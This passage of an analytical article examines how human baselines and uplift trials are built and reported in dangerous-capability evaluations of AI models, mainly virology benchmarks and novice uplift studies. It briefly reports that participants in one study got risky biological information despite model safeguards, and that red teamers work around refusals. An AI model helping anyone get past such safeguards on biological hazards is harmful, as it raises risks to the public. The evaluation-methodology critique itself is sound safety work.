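The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much a time horizon estimate can depend on participants' motivation. It uses a different kind of time horizon, apparently the task length at which a model's success rate falls to the human rate. When the success curves for the model and for humans run close together, a small change in either can greatly shift the point where they cross. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks,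 Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moved much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

### Experts who use AI

The studies above differ on whether human experts may use AI. For most of its longer tasks, METR banned AI tools, recorded people's screens and excluded attempts that broke the rule. It allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised the human scores. TasteVal's experts had to think for themselves, but an AI agent did all their coding, so this baseline measures people who had a lot of help from AI.

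Whether experts may use AI can determine whether a new model scores above or below them. Suppose ten biologists score 45% without AI and 62% with last year's best model. A new model that scores 60% is well above the first baseline and slightly below the second.

The right comparison depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether a model has reached expert level, experts without AI are the natural reference point, and their scores are easier to compare across years. To measure how much risk a new model adds, the comparison group should have the AI tools that are already public, because an attacker would have them too. To find out whether AI could replace researchers, a developer could compare the model alone with experts who use the same model. If the experts score no higher than the model alone, they are adding nothing on that task.

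Baselines in which people use AI go out of date quickly. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a single task, but it shows that "experts with AI" is too vague unless the developer names the model.

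Baselines without AI may change as well. A programmer who has worked with AI every day for two years might be slower without it than before they started using it. Their times would make tasks look longer, so the models' measured time horizons would rise even if the models had not improved.

A developer could measure both baselines with the same people by having each expert answer half of the questions with AI and half without. Half of the experts would use AI on one set of questions and the rest would use it on the other set, so that neither condition had the easier questions. This would cost little more than a single baseline, although each score would be based on half as many answers.

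## Baselines borrowed from earlier studies

Instead of recruiting people for a human comparison, a developer can use a reused baseline, which is a human score that an earlier study measured, often at another organisation. A report that copies the score may leave out the description of the experts, the test format, the exact questions and the date. Several developers have compared their models with the same virologists' average of 22.1% from the Virology Capabilities Test.

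### Why developers borrow

Developers borrow baselines partly because new ones are expensive. An average expert attempt at a TasteVal task cost over $9,000, and few developers will pay that much when somebody has already published a score. Suitable experts are also scarce. SecureBio, the pandemic prevention organisation that created the virology test, recruited virologists by email and by talking to dozens of them at a conference, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. If five developers each wanted their own baseline, they would have to approach many of the same people, and anyone who had already seen the questions could not fairly take the test again.

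A shared baseline also makes models easier to compare. If two models both score 50%, but one developer's experts averaged 45% and the other's averaged 55%, the first model would count as above expert level and the second as below it. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, uses the virology test because it comes close to a common standard. Anthropic had noted in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Borrowed scores also make broad surveys possible. Ho and Berg charted models against experts on a range of biology and chemistry tests without testing anyone themselves.

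### The virologists behind the 22.1%

SecureBio asked virologists to write questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. The virologists had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Together, 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

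The 22.1% comes from expert virologists with internet access. SecureBio gave them sets of questions that matched their declared specialisms. The 68 people who wrote the questions are not the baseline sample. SecureBio's announcement doesn't include the number of virologists who took the test or how long they had.

The percentiles in the announcement suggest a minimum number of virologists. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th. If SecureBio rounded to the nearest whole number, there must have been at least 16 virologists, because 15 / 16 is 93.75% but 14 / 15 is 93.3%. A group of 36 would also fit, with the three models beating 34, 29 and 27 people.

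The specialists' 22.1% average was earned under strict scoring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that each question lists four to ten statements, and that a test-taker earns credit only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time. With ten statements, the same score would require 86% accuracy on each. On the same simple assumption, a model that scores 52% on five-statement questions, more than twice the experts' average, would need about 88% accuracy per statement, compared with the experts' 74%.

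The answer key also represents the consensus of a few virologists, so the score partly measures how well one virologist predicts what others think. SecureBio was surprised at how poorly individual experts predicted this. It also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right about some of these, the experts may also have lost marks for correct answers.

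The virologists answered only questions in their own fields, while a model usually answers every question. This can distort the comparison if some fields are harder. Suppose half of the questions concern cell culture, where a model scores 60%, and half concern microscopy, where it scores 40%. Its overall score is 50%. If 80% of the experts' questions were about microscopy, the model would average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% on the experts' mix. SecureBio avoided this problem in its percentiles by scoring each model on the same questions that each expert answered. Developers usually just compare the model's overall score with the experts' 22.1%.

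### How developers cite the figure

In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats 22.1% as the threshold for a notable score on this test. The model scored 57.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. The model's test conditions seem fairly close to the virologists', because Anthropic used the version with images and apparently gave the model search tools. However, Anthropic reports the best score from several saved versions of the model, while the human figure is an average. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for a description of the test and does not say in this one who the virologists were.

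Because OpenAI uses the same group's estimated 80th percentile of 31%, a model that scored 27% would be above Anthropic's line and below OpenAI's.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has changed its comparison several times. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 61% for the model and 22% for humans, but the model answered only the text questions, while the virologists' average covers questions with images too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 54% for the new model and the same 22% for humans. xAI also changed the score of an older model, Grok 4, from 60% to 55% without explaining why. Perhaps it had added the image questions.

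In both cards, xAI warns that borrowed baselines probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's particular field. The warning makes sense for tests where biologists answered questions from outside their fields, but it fits the virology test less well, because SecureBio had matched the questions to the experts. xAI also reused some of its own conclusions. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes that the model does worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test about genetic cloning, although the card's table shows 67% for the model and 60% for humans. That was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46%.

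By July 2026, xAI's model cards no longer included the human scores. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 gives a virology score of 65.5%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 67.4%. The Grok 4.6 score is about three times the virologists' 22.1%. xAI concludes that both models are below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses), but the biology sections do not give the thresholds' values. xAI could have good reasons for setting its threshold above Grok 4.6's score, but readers cannot judge them from the card.

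Reflection AI gives a much fuller account for Beam, its first open-weight model (one that anybody can download). It used a July 2026 revision of the virology test, which has 279 questions, and tested Beam on the 107 without images. It compared Beam's 52% with a human score of 21.1% on the text-only questions, and states the format and scoring rule. It does not say how many virologists the human score is based on, or how SecureBio obtained a human score for the revised test. The original had only 101 text questions, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten at least six. Either virologists answered the new questions, or the 21.1% covers only the old ones.

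| Developer | Model | Model's score | Human score cited | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 61% | 22% | Text only |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 54% | 22% | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 22.1% | With images |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | None | Apparently with images |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | None | Apparently with images |
| Reflection AI | Beam | 52% | 21.1% | Text only, revised version |

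The human scores with and without images are only a point apart, so xAI's use of the full-test average for text questions probably made little difference. The model scores are harder to compare. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions, and its 52.0% was the highest score SecureBio had measured. Yet xAI had reported 61% for Grok 4.1 five months earlier. SecureBio may not have tested Grok 4.1. The text-only questions might also have been easier for that model, or xAI might have used an easier answer format, since its card specifies only "multiple-choice".

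### One correct answer or all of them

The virology test exists in a single-answer format and a stricter multiple-response format, which the virologists took. On a single-answer question with five options, a guesser has a 20% chance of picking the correct answer. If one or more of the five could be correct, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible selections, and the chance falls to about 3%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that OpenAI used the single-answer format in its o3 report of April 2025. Both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio tested the two models in the multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

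In the multiple-response format, o3 led the virologists by 22 points. Comparing its single-answer score of 59% with their multiple-response score of 22.1% inflates the lead to 37 points. A fixed conversion can't correct for this, because o3's multiple-response score was 75% of its single-answer score, while o1's was only 59% of its single-answer score. Applying o3's ratio to the virologists suggests that they would have scored about 30% in the single-answer format, and applying o1's suggests about 37%.

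Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have been saturated and therefore unable to show o3's improvement. But 59% is far below full marks, so this would require many of the remaining questions to be flawed or nearly impossible. Chance could also easily have hidden a real improvement of several points. With about 320 questions, each model's score has a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change in scores.

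Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models, but it gave no human scores, so readers couldn't tell how the model compared with experts. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with expert scores from three published studies. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

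The new chart is much more informative, but its virology comparison mixes two versions of the test. Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the experts took the multiple-response version, while Gemini's score came from an easier one. The chart therefore exaggerates Gemini's lead. The order is probably still right, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% when SecureBio tested it on the multiple-response version, 15.5 points above the virologists.

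Two tests with the same name may not be comparable, as with ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory protocols. xAI cites a human score of 79% for the multiple-choice version, while OpenAI sets a threshold of 54% for its written-answer version. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on a written-answer version, which is about level with the first figure and about 26 points above the second. The second comparison is doubtful even though both versions require written answers, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on OpenAI's version. Such a large difference between two leading models suggests that the companies use different questions or grade the answers differently.

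### How a baseline ages

Even a perfectly matched baseline becomes less useful over time, partly because test questions can leak into a model's training data. Suppose a model would score 45% on unseen questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56%, while the human baseline stays the same. The test's maker can replace the leaked questions, but then needs human scores for the new ones.

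The experts also change over time. After the virology test, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. A new group of virologists would probably answer differently. Internet access now also includes the AI-written answers that search engines show above their results. A virologist who copied Claude Mythos Preview's answers would score 57.4%. The 22.1% is still a reasonable estimate of how well specialists did without AI, but it is little guide to what a virologist with today's tools can do.

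A baseline can also become too easy to beat. Models have outscored the median virologist since Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. SecureBio's percentiles were informative for longer, but the top models have now reached the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro and then the pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol later beat all earlier models on three benchmarks, but percentiles can't show that improvement because they stop at 100.

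### When a borrowed baseline is good enough

Reusing an expert baseline is safest when the model and the experts answered the same questions in the same format, and when the developer limits its claim to experts like those in the original study. The match need not be perfect if the model's lead is large. For example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 35 points above the virologists' average. No plausible difference in the number of virologists or the choice of questions would reverse that result, so Anthropic can safely conclude that the model answers such questions better than the average virologist in the study.

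Close results need much more care. xAI reports 79% on ProtocolQA for both Grok 4.20 and humans, and concludes that the model matches or outperforms humans on such questions. A slightly stronger group of biologists could have outscored the model. Before drawing a conclusion from a tie, a developer should find out who the people were and what help they had, or test a new group.

The type of score matters too. SecureBio describes 31% on another of its tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, as a score that exceeds the median expert's, so the median must be lower. Reflection AI repeats this description but measures Beam's 30-point lead from 31%, so Beam's lead over the median expert is more than 30 points.

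A percentile also depends on how many questions each person answered. On SecureBio's World Class Biology test, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. If each answer is right or wrong, that person could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. SecureBio still put the model at the 100th percentile. This is reasonable given such a small sample, but readers who see only the percentile would not know about the exception.

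A developer can include most of the necessary facts in a short passage. For the virology test, it might write: "Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared specialisms. They took the original 322-question version and had to select all correct statements. Our model answered the 101 text-only questions in the same format." The passage should also give the number of virologists, their time limit, the year and whether they could use AI. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires such details in the model report so that readers do not need to look them up in older documents.

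## Participants and control groups in uplift trials

An uplift trial needs new participants, unlike a borrowed baseline. In the hypothetical trial of 40 novices, the control group averaged 30% and the treatment group 45%. Both averages depend on who took part, how the developer assigned participants to groups, and which tools each group could use.

### Recruiting and screening novices

Developers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit people who resemble attackers in some respects. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with the researchers who ran them. The median trial had 110 participants, and most researchers recruited them through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most laboratory studies will use college students, who are probably motivated and already familiar with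 AI. McCaslin and colleagues say practical constraints may also lead organisations to test their own employees, or only people with security clearance. An AI company's employees may be better with technology than many attackers, and people with clearance may know much more about the subject.

Researchers then screen out people who know too much to count as novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial with 153 participants, accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. But half the participants came from biological fields, so many presumably knew some of the theory.

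The cut-off can change the result a great deal. Suppose half of each group in the invented trial are biology students, who average 40% with the internet alone, and the rest are complete beginners, who average 20%. With the model, both students and beginners average 45%. The overall scores are still 30% and 45%, an uplift ratio of 1.5, but the ratio is 45 / 20 = 2.25 for the beginners and only about 1.1 for the students. A reader who knows only that the participants were "novices" cannot tell how much the model would help someone with no background in biology.

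Most screening also depends on what applicants say about themselves, and people who want a paid place have a reason to understate their experience. A short knowledge test before the trial would catch some who do and show whether the two groups started with equal knowledge.

### Assigning people to groups

Random assignment matters because people who choose to work with AI may differ from those who don't. If the volunteers for the AI group would have outscored the others by 8 points even without AI, a true effect of 15 points would look like 23. Developers therefore need to state in the model report how they assigned people and whether staff could see the next assignment in advance. Staff who can see it may steer a promising applicant into the AI group, even without meaning to.

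A small trial is much more precise if each person works in both conditions, on different questions. Suppose people's abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the luck in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten people split into two groups of five, the standard error of the difference is √(15² + 5²) × √(2/5) = 10 points. If all ten work in both conditions, their differences in ability cancel out, and the standard error falls to 5 × √(2/10), or about 2.2 points.

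When the same participants work both with and without the model, they can carry over what they learned from it. Someone who gets a good explanation of cell culture from a model on Monday can use it in the control condition on Tuesday. This raises the control score and makes the model look less useful.

Participants who quit can undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose the treatment group averages 45% and a control group of 20 would average 30%, for an uplift ratio of 1.5. If the five weakest people in the control group quit, and they would have averaged 15%, the other 15 average (20 × 30 − 5 × 15) / 15 = 35%, and the ratio falls to 1.29. Researchers can avoid this bias by counting everyone they assigned, including people who quit, but readers need to know how many quit in each group.

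Everyone in an uplift trial knows which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. People in the control group may be discouraged because they didn't get the AI, which would exaggerate the uplift. Or they may try harder to prove they can manage without it.

### What "internet only" means

Most trials describe the control condition as internet access without AI, which is hard to arrange because search results include AI-written answers. If such answers raised the control group's average from 30% to 36%, the uplift ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, even with the same model and a treatment group that still averaged 45%. Either ratio could be useful, since the first measures what AI adds to an internet without it and the second measures what the tested model adds to the internet as it is now.

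McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of a control group with "2023 level online resources" as one way to exclude AI. Researchers can't fully recreate the internet of 2023, though. They can hide the AI answers in search results, but ordinary web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text.

Restricting the control group too much causes the opposite error. In the trial of 153 novices, participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging. This prevented them from getting help from other people, or from any AI those people might have used. But a real novice could ask strangers for advice, so the control group may have been weaker than a determined person with an internet connection. The treatment group could not ask strangers either, but it could ask a model the same questions.

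A developer should list which online resources the control group could use, because "internet access" can mean anything from unrestricted browsing to a short list of approved websites.

### Blocking, logging and exit surveys

Asking control group participants not to use AI is the weakest way to keep them from using it. Researchers can also provide laptops that block AI websites, or block the sites on the whole network, and the trial of 153 novices used both methods. Researchers must update these blocks as new AI tools appear, and the blocks don't work on a participant's own phone at home.

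Logging software records which sites participants visit and what they ask a model. It can reveal an AI tool that the researchers forgot to block, but only on the devices they monitor. Researchers have to ask participants about AI use at home. In the same trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If everybody who uses the model gains D points, the measured difference is

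D × (1 − c − u)

where c is the share of the control group that uses the model anyway and u is the share of the treatment group that doesn't use it. In the invented trial, D is 15 points. If 10% of the control group cheats and 20% of the treatment group ignores the model, the measured difference is 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 points. A reader who knows both shares can divide 10.5 by 0.7 to recover the 15 points. This assumes that cheats gain as much from AI as other people do.

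The four people who reported using AI were about 5% of the 76, so on this assumption their use would have hidden at most about 5% of the effect. It probably hid much less, because none of them reported using AI in more than a quarter of sessions. But people may not admit to breaking the rules of a study that pays them. If another 12 had used AI heavily without reporting it, the share would have been 21%.

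Excluding control participants who admit to using AI doesn't fully solve the problem. If struggling participants are the most likely to use it, the remaining control group will look stronger than a typical group of novices. Researchers can report the results with and without these participants, as they did in this trial, where excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The control group can also get the model's advice second-hand if classmates in different groups compare notes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to the way people might affect each other, which could mean assigning whole classes to one condition. This reduces sharing between the groups but makes the trial less precise. By the formula in the discussion of expert samples, 40 students in eight classes of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within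 each class, provide about as much information as 18 independent people (40 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)).

### Models, safeguards and AI skills in the treatment group

The treatment group's score depends first on which models it used. Participants with several models can check one against another, which may help them, but then a developer cannot attribute the gain to its own model. Models may also change during a trial, and Paskov and colleagues consider this the only one of their nine challenges for uplift trials that is specific to language models. In the trial of 153 novices, which had 39 sessions, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result is an average over several models, most of them older than these two. Researchers could have kept the same versions throughout, but the trial would then have been slightly out of date before it ended.

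Whether safeguards are on matters just as much. Suppose the invented model refuses to help with a fifth of the questions, and the treatment group scores the same 30% on these as the control group. The treatment group's average falls from 45% to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42%, so the measured effect is 12 points instead of 15. A trial with safeguards on tests the product the public can use, while a trial with them off tests what the model could do for someone who got around them. In the trial of 153 novices, the safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off.

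Skill with AI varies a lot between people. Some don't know that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Some of the researchers interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had seen people rely on the model so much that they forgot to search the internet. Most of the interviewees thought that participants in a trial of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or experience.

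All 153 novices in the trial received four hours of training before being assigned to groups. The lessons used general examples instead of the study's own tasks, so they were unlikely to give either group a head start. As a side effect, the control group may also have learned to use a tool it was supposed to avoid at home.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

One of the most widely quoted uplift results comes from a February 2026 study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with biology problems on a computer, without laboratory work. The study used eight task sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest task.

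Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, ten people from mostly non-STEM backgrounds, such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the treatment and control conditions from one task to the next. In the other, 47 different people with STEM backgrounds and Python skills did the longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most completed only one task.

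The control group could search the internet. The treatment group could also use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models from 2025. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of accuracies exaggerates the gain. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The control group was right about 5% of the time, so its odds were 5 / 95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%, close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose about 3.5-fold, with an interval of roughly 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold.

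The distinction matters when people compare studies. Gupta and colleagues list the result as a "4.16× accuracy uplift" in the same table as Anthropic's uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The two figures would not be on the same scale even if the tasks and scoring were the same.

The gains also varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
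| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment coding task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology is the only one of the eight task sets where the treatment group did not score higher. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, which AI would otherwise have helped people find, and they think this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, giving the control group a single document can hide most of a model's uplift. A mistake in the instructions also complicates the result. The researchers left out a section that participants needed for 3 of the 10 scoring criteria in the final part, so they scored people on the other seven.

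### How well the study controlled AI use and experience

The safeguards against AI use in the control group were fairly weak. Participants had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI answers, so anyone who forgot would have seen them. The study platform logged calls to its own models but could not detect the use of a chatbot on another device. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked in person for hourly pay without performance bonuses.

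That argument is reasonable for the ten people on the written tasks, but it doesn't cover the 47 on the coding tasks. Off-platform use would also make the true uplift larger than measured, so it cannot explain the large gains on most tasks.

Hourly pay without bonuses weakens the incentive to persist, and participants could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since the last 30-minute check. The control group may have given up on questions that a determined person would have solved. Participants with AI needed less persistence because a model could answer in seconds. The pay scheme may therefore have exaggerated the uplift, although it is hard to say by how much. Participants still had some financial reason to keep working, since they earned $28 an hour on the written tasks and $50 on the coding tasks.

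Not all participants were typical novices. Scale AI notes in its summary that some had experience with evaluating models and writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues mention "expert red teamers", people who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. Such people probably get more out of a model than a beginner would. Zhang and colleagues determined who was a biology novice from self-reported backgrounds, which they list only for the ten people on the written tasks. One of the ten was studying computer science, and another was taking a master's in psychology with a focus on neuroscience. A participant in the control condition mentioned relying on experience from "past wet lab work".

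The participants' experience matters most for the study's claim about safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. But this figure comes from an AI system that searched participants' written comments for complaints about safeguards. The figure therefore counts people who did not mention a problem, and the comment form had no question specifically about safeguards. Red teamers may also be so used to working around refusals that they don't think to mention them.

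The percentage doesn't match the number of participants either. It would fit 69 out of 77, but the study had only 57 people, and not all of them used AI. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues counted some people once for each set of tasks. The same AI system also found "LLM refusal" in the comments of 22% of the control group, which had no models to use. These problems make the original percentage only weak evidence that safeguards hardly hinder ordinary novices.

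### Novices with AI against experts

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. They averaged 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the virologists, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0% for the experts. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for the novices.

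The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices had up to 90 minutes on each of these three tests, or three to six times as long. Time alone was clearly not enough for the novices, who scored only 5.1% on the virology test without AI. But experts know which papers to look for, so they could have made better use of another hour. With equal time, they might have closed a gap of 5.5 points.

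Chance could also explain the gap. The novices answered 60 of the virology questions. If two people answered each one with AI, their average score is based on about 120 answers and has a margin of error of about 8 points. On the pathogen test, which had 40 questions, the margin is about 11 points, slightly more than the 10.3-point lead. The real uncertainty is greater, because these margins treat every answer as independent when the same ten people gave all of them. The experts' higher score on the molecular biology test is no more certain.

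The control group's scores are so low that AI almost certainly made a large difference on the virology and pathogen tests. On the comparison with experts, a more cautious conclusion is that AI brought novices close to the level of specialists who worked quickly and without AI. This doesn't show that the novices could replace specialists, because specialists could use the same models and would be better at spotting the models' mistakes.

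### Why models alone often beat novices who use them

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than the novices did with help from several models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the scores. If three models score 50%, 40% and 30%, a novice who picks one at random for each question and copies its answer will average 40%, 10 points below the best model. About half of the participants said they were unsure which model to trust when they compared answers. The researchers could tell which model was best on each test only because they had the answer key.

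Novices also change models' correct answers. Suppose a model is right on half of the questions, and a novice replaces 30% of its answers with their own, which are right 5% of the time. If the novice can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, the score falls to 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 = 36.5%. Replacing an answer helps only if the novice is more likely than the model to be right on that question. Most participants in the study tried to check the models' answers, but checking answers about virology is hard for people who don't know the subject. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

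The way people ask a question also affects the model's answer. The researchers gave each model the full question and told it to select every correct statement. A novice may paraphrase the question, leave out an important detail or ask for the single best answer. One participant noticed that a model gave different answers depending on whether it had seen the answer choices.

The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more on open-ended problems, but the evidence for this is thin. The novices' score is consistent with 5 correct answers out of 18, so their lead amounts to little more than one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data for this test early because some participants had found its questions online. The novices could search the web, while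 the models apparently answered without it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that model reports give the scores of people alone, the model alone and people using the model. The gap between the last two indicates how much uplift could still come from better use of the same model. On the molecular biology test, a novice who had copied the best model's answers would have scored 49.2%, compared with the experts' 32.5%.

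## Outcome measures, graders and comparison models in uplift trials

Even with suitable participants and a well-run control group, a trial's result can depend on how researchers score people's work, who scores it, and whether they compare the new model with no AI or with an earlier model.

### One trial, several results

Suppose the 40 novices in the invented trial work through a laboratory task with five steps instead of answering questions. One person in each group of 20 finishes, but people with the model usually get further before they get stuck:

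| Outcome | Control group | Treatment group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all five steps | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Average number of steps completed | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Completed at least three steps | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 2.2 |

From the same trial, a developer could truthfully report that no more people finished the task with the model than without it, or that more than twice as many got past the halfway point. If the decision threshold is a ratio of 2 between the two groups, the choice of outcome determines whether the model crosses it.

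The share of participants who finish is usually the measure closest to the real danger, but finishing can be so rare that researchers learn almost nothing from a small trial. The average number of steps completed uses every participant's results, but it counts progress from no steps to one as much as progress from four to five.

Written work needs a rubric, which is a list of points that graders check. A high rubric score can hide fatal mistakes. For example, one laboratory protocol might earn 80 of 96 points but contain three errors that would each ruin the experiment, while another earns only 60 points but has no such errors and could work.

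Researchers should therefore choose the main outcome before they see any results. If a model has no effect and they test four independent outcomes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance is lower in practice because outcomes from the same people tend to be correlated. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to emphasise the outcome with the smallest effect. It can still report every outcome if it states which one it chose in advance.

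### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic describes two trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

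| Group | Size | Period for the 16 hours | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated | Missing from the text |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | Not applicable | 4.0 |
| Internet only, earlier trial | 11 people | 4 days | Missing from the text |
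| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 people | 4 days | 5.6 |

People with Mythos Preview had 35% fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6. The improvement was only 20% when measured by failures avoided, which rose from 11.4 to 13.7 out of 18 on average. The best protocol with each model had two critical failures, so the best result did not improve. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so the completion rate was zero with both models.

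Anthropic would have considered the result of this trial notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18. It doesn't explain why it chose 10% or say when it set this threshold.

The threshold is an average of 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. If the failures were equally likely and independent, that average would mean a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and about 15% of protocols (0.9¹⁸) would have none. The share would be about 0.7% at Mythos Preview's average of 4.3, roughly 27 times the 0.03% at Opus 4.6's average of 6.6. These rough estimates are probably too low, because a skilled participant tends to avoid many of the failures at once. Anthropic also points out that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out in the laboratory.

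Anthropic's text gives no average rubric scores. *Section 2*, an online summary of this part of the card, takes them from Anthropic's chart and reports a range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68. The 0.68 comes from the five attempts that Mythos Preview made alone, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model helped people. Dividing the two scores therefore doesn't give an uplift ratio, although the result, 2.5, is close to the 2.53 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.

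According to Anthropic, those attempts scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used the model. There were 12 of these people, so each attempt beat between 6 and 10 of them. The people's average score was therefore probably below 0.68, and the uplift ratio below 2.5.

### The scenario trial

In the second trial, ten biologists with similar backgrounds had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a hypothetical biological catastrophe. All ten used Mythos Preview with web search, and several outside experts graded the plans independently. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it and that somebody could credibly carry it out. The results also had to be distinguishable from those of earlier models.

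No plan met this standard. The graders found technical gaps in even the best ones and considered the results similar to those of earlier models. Anthropic gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close the best plan came.

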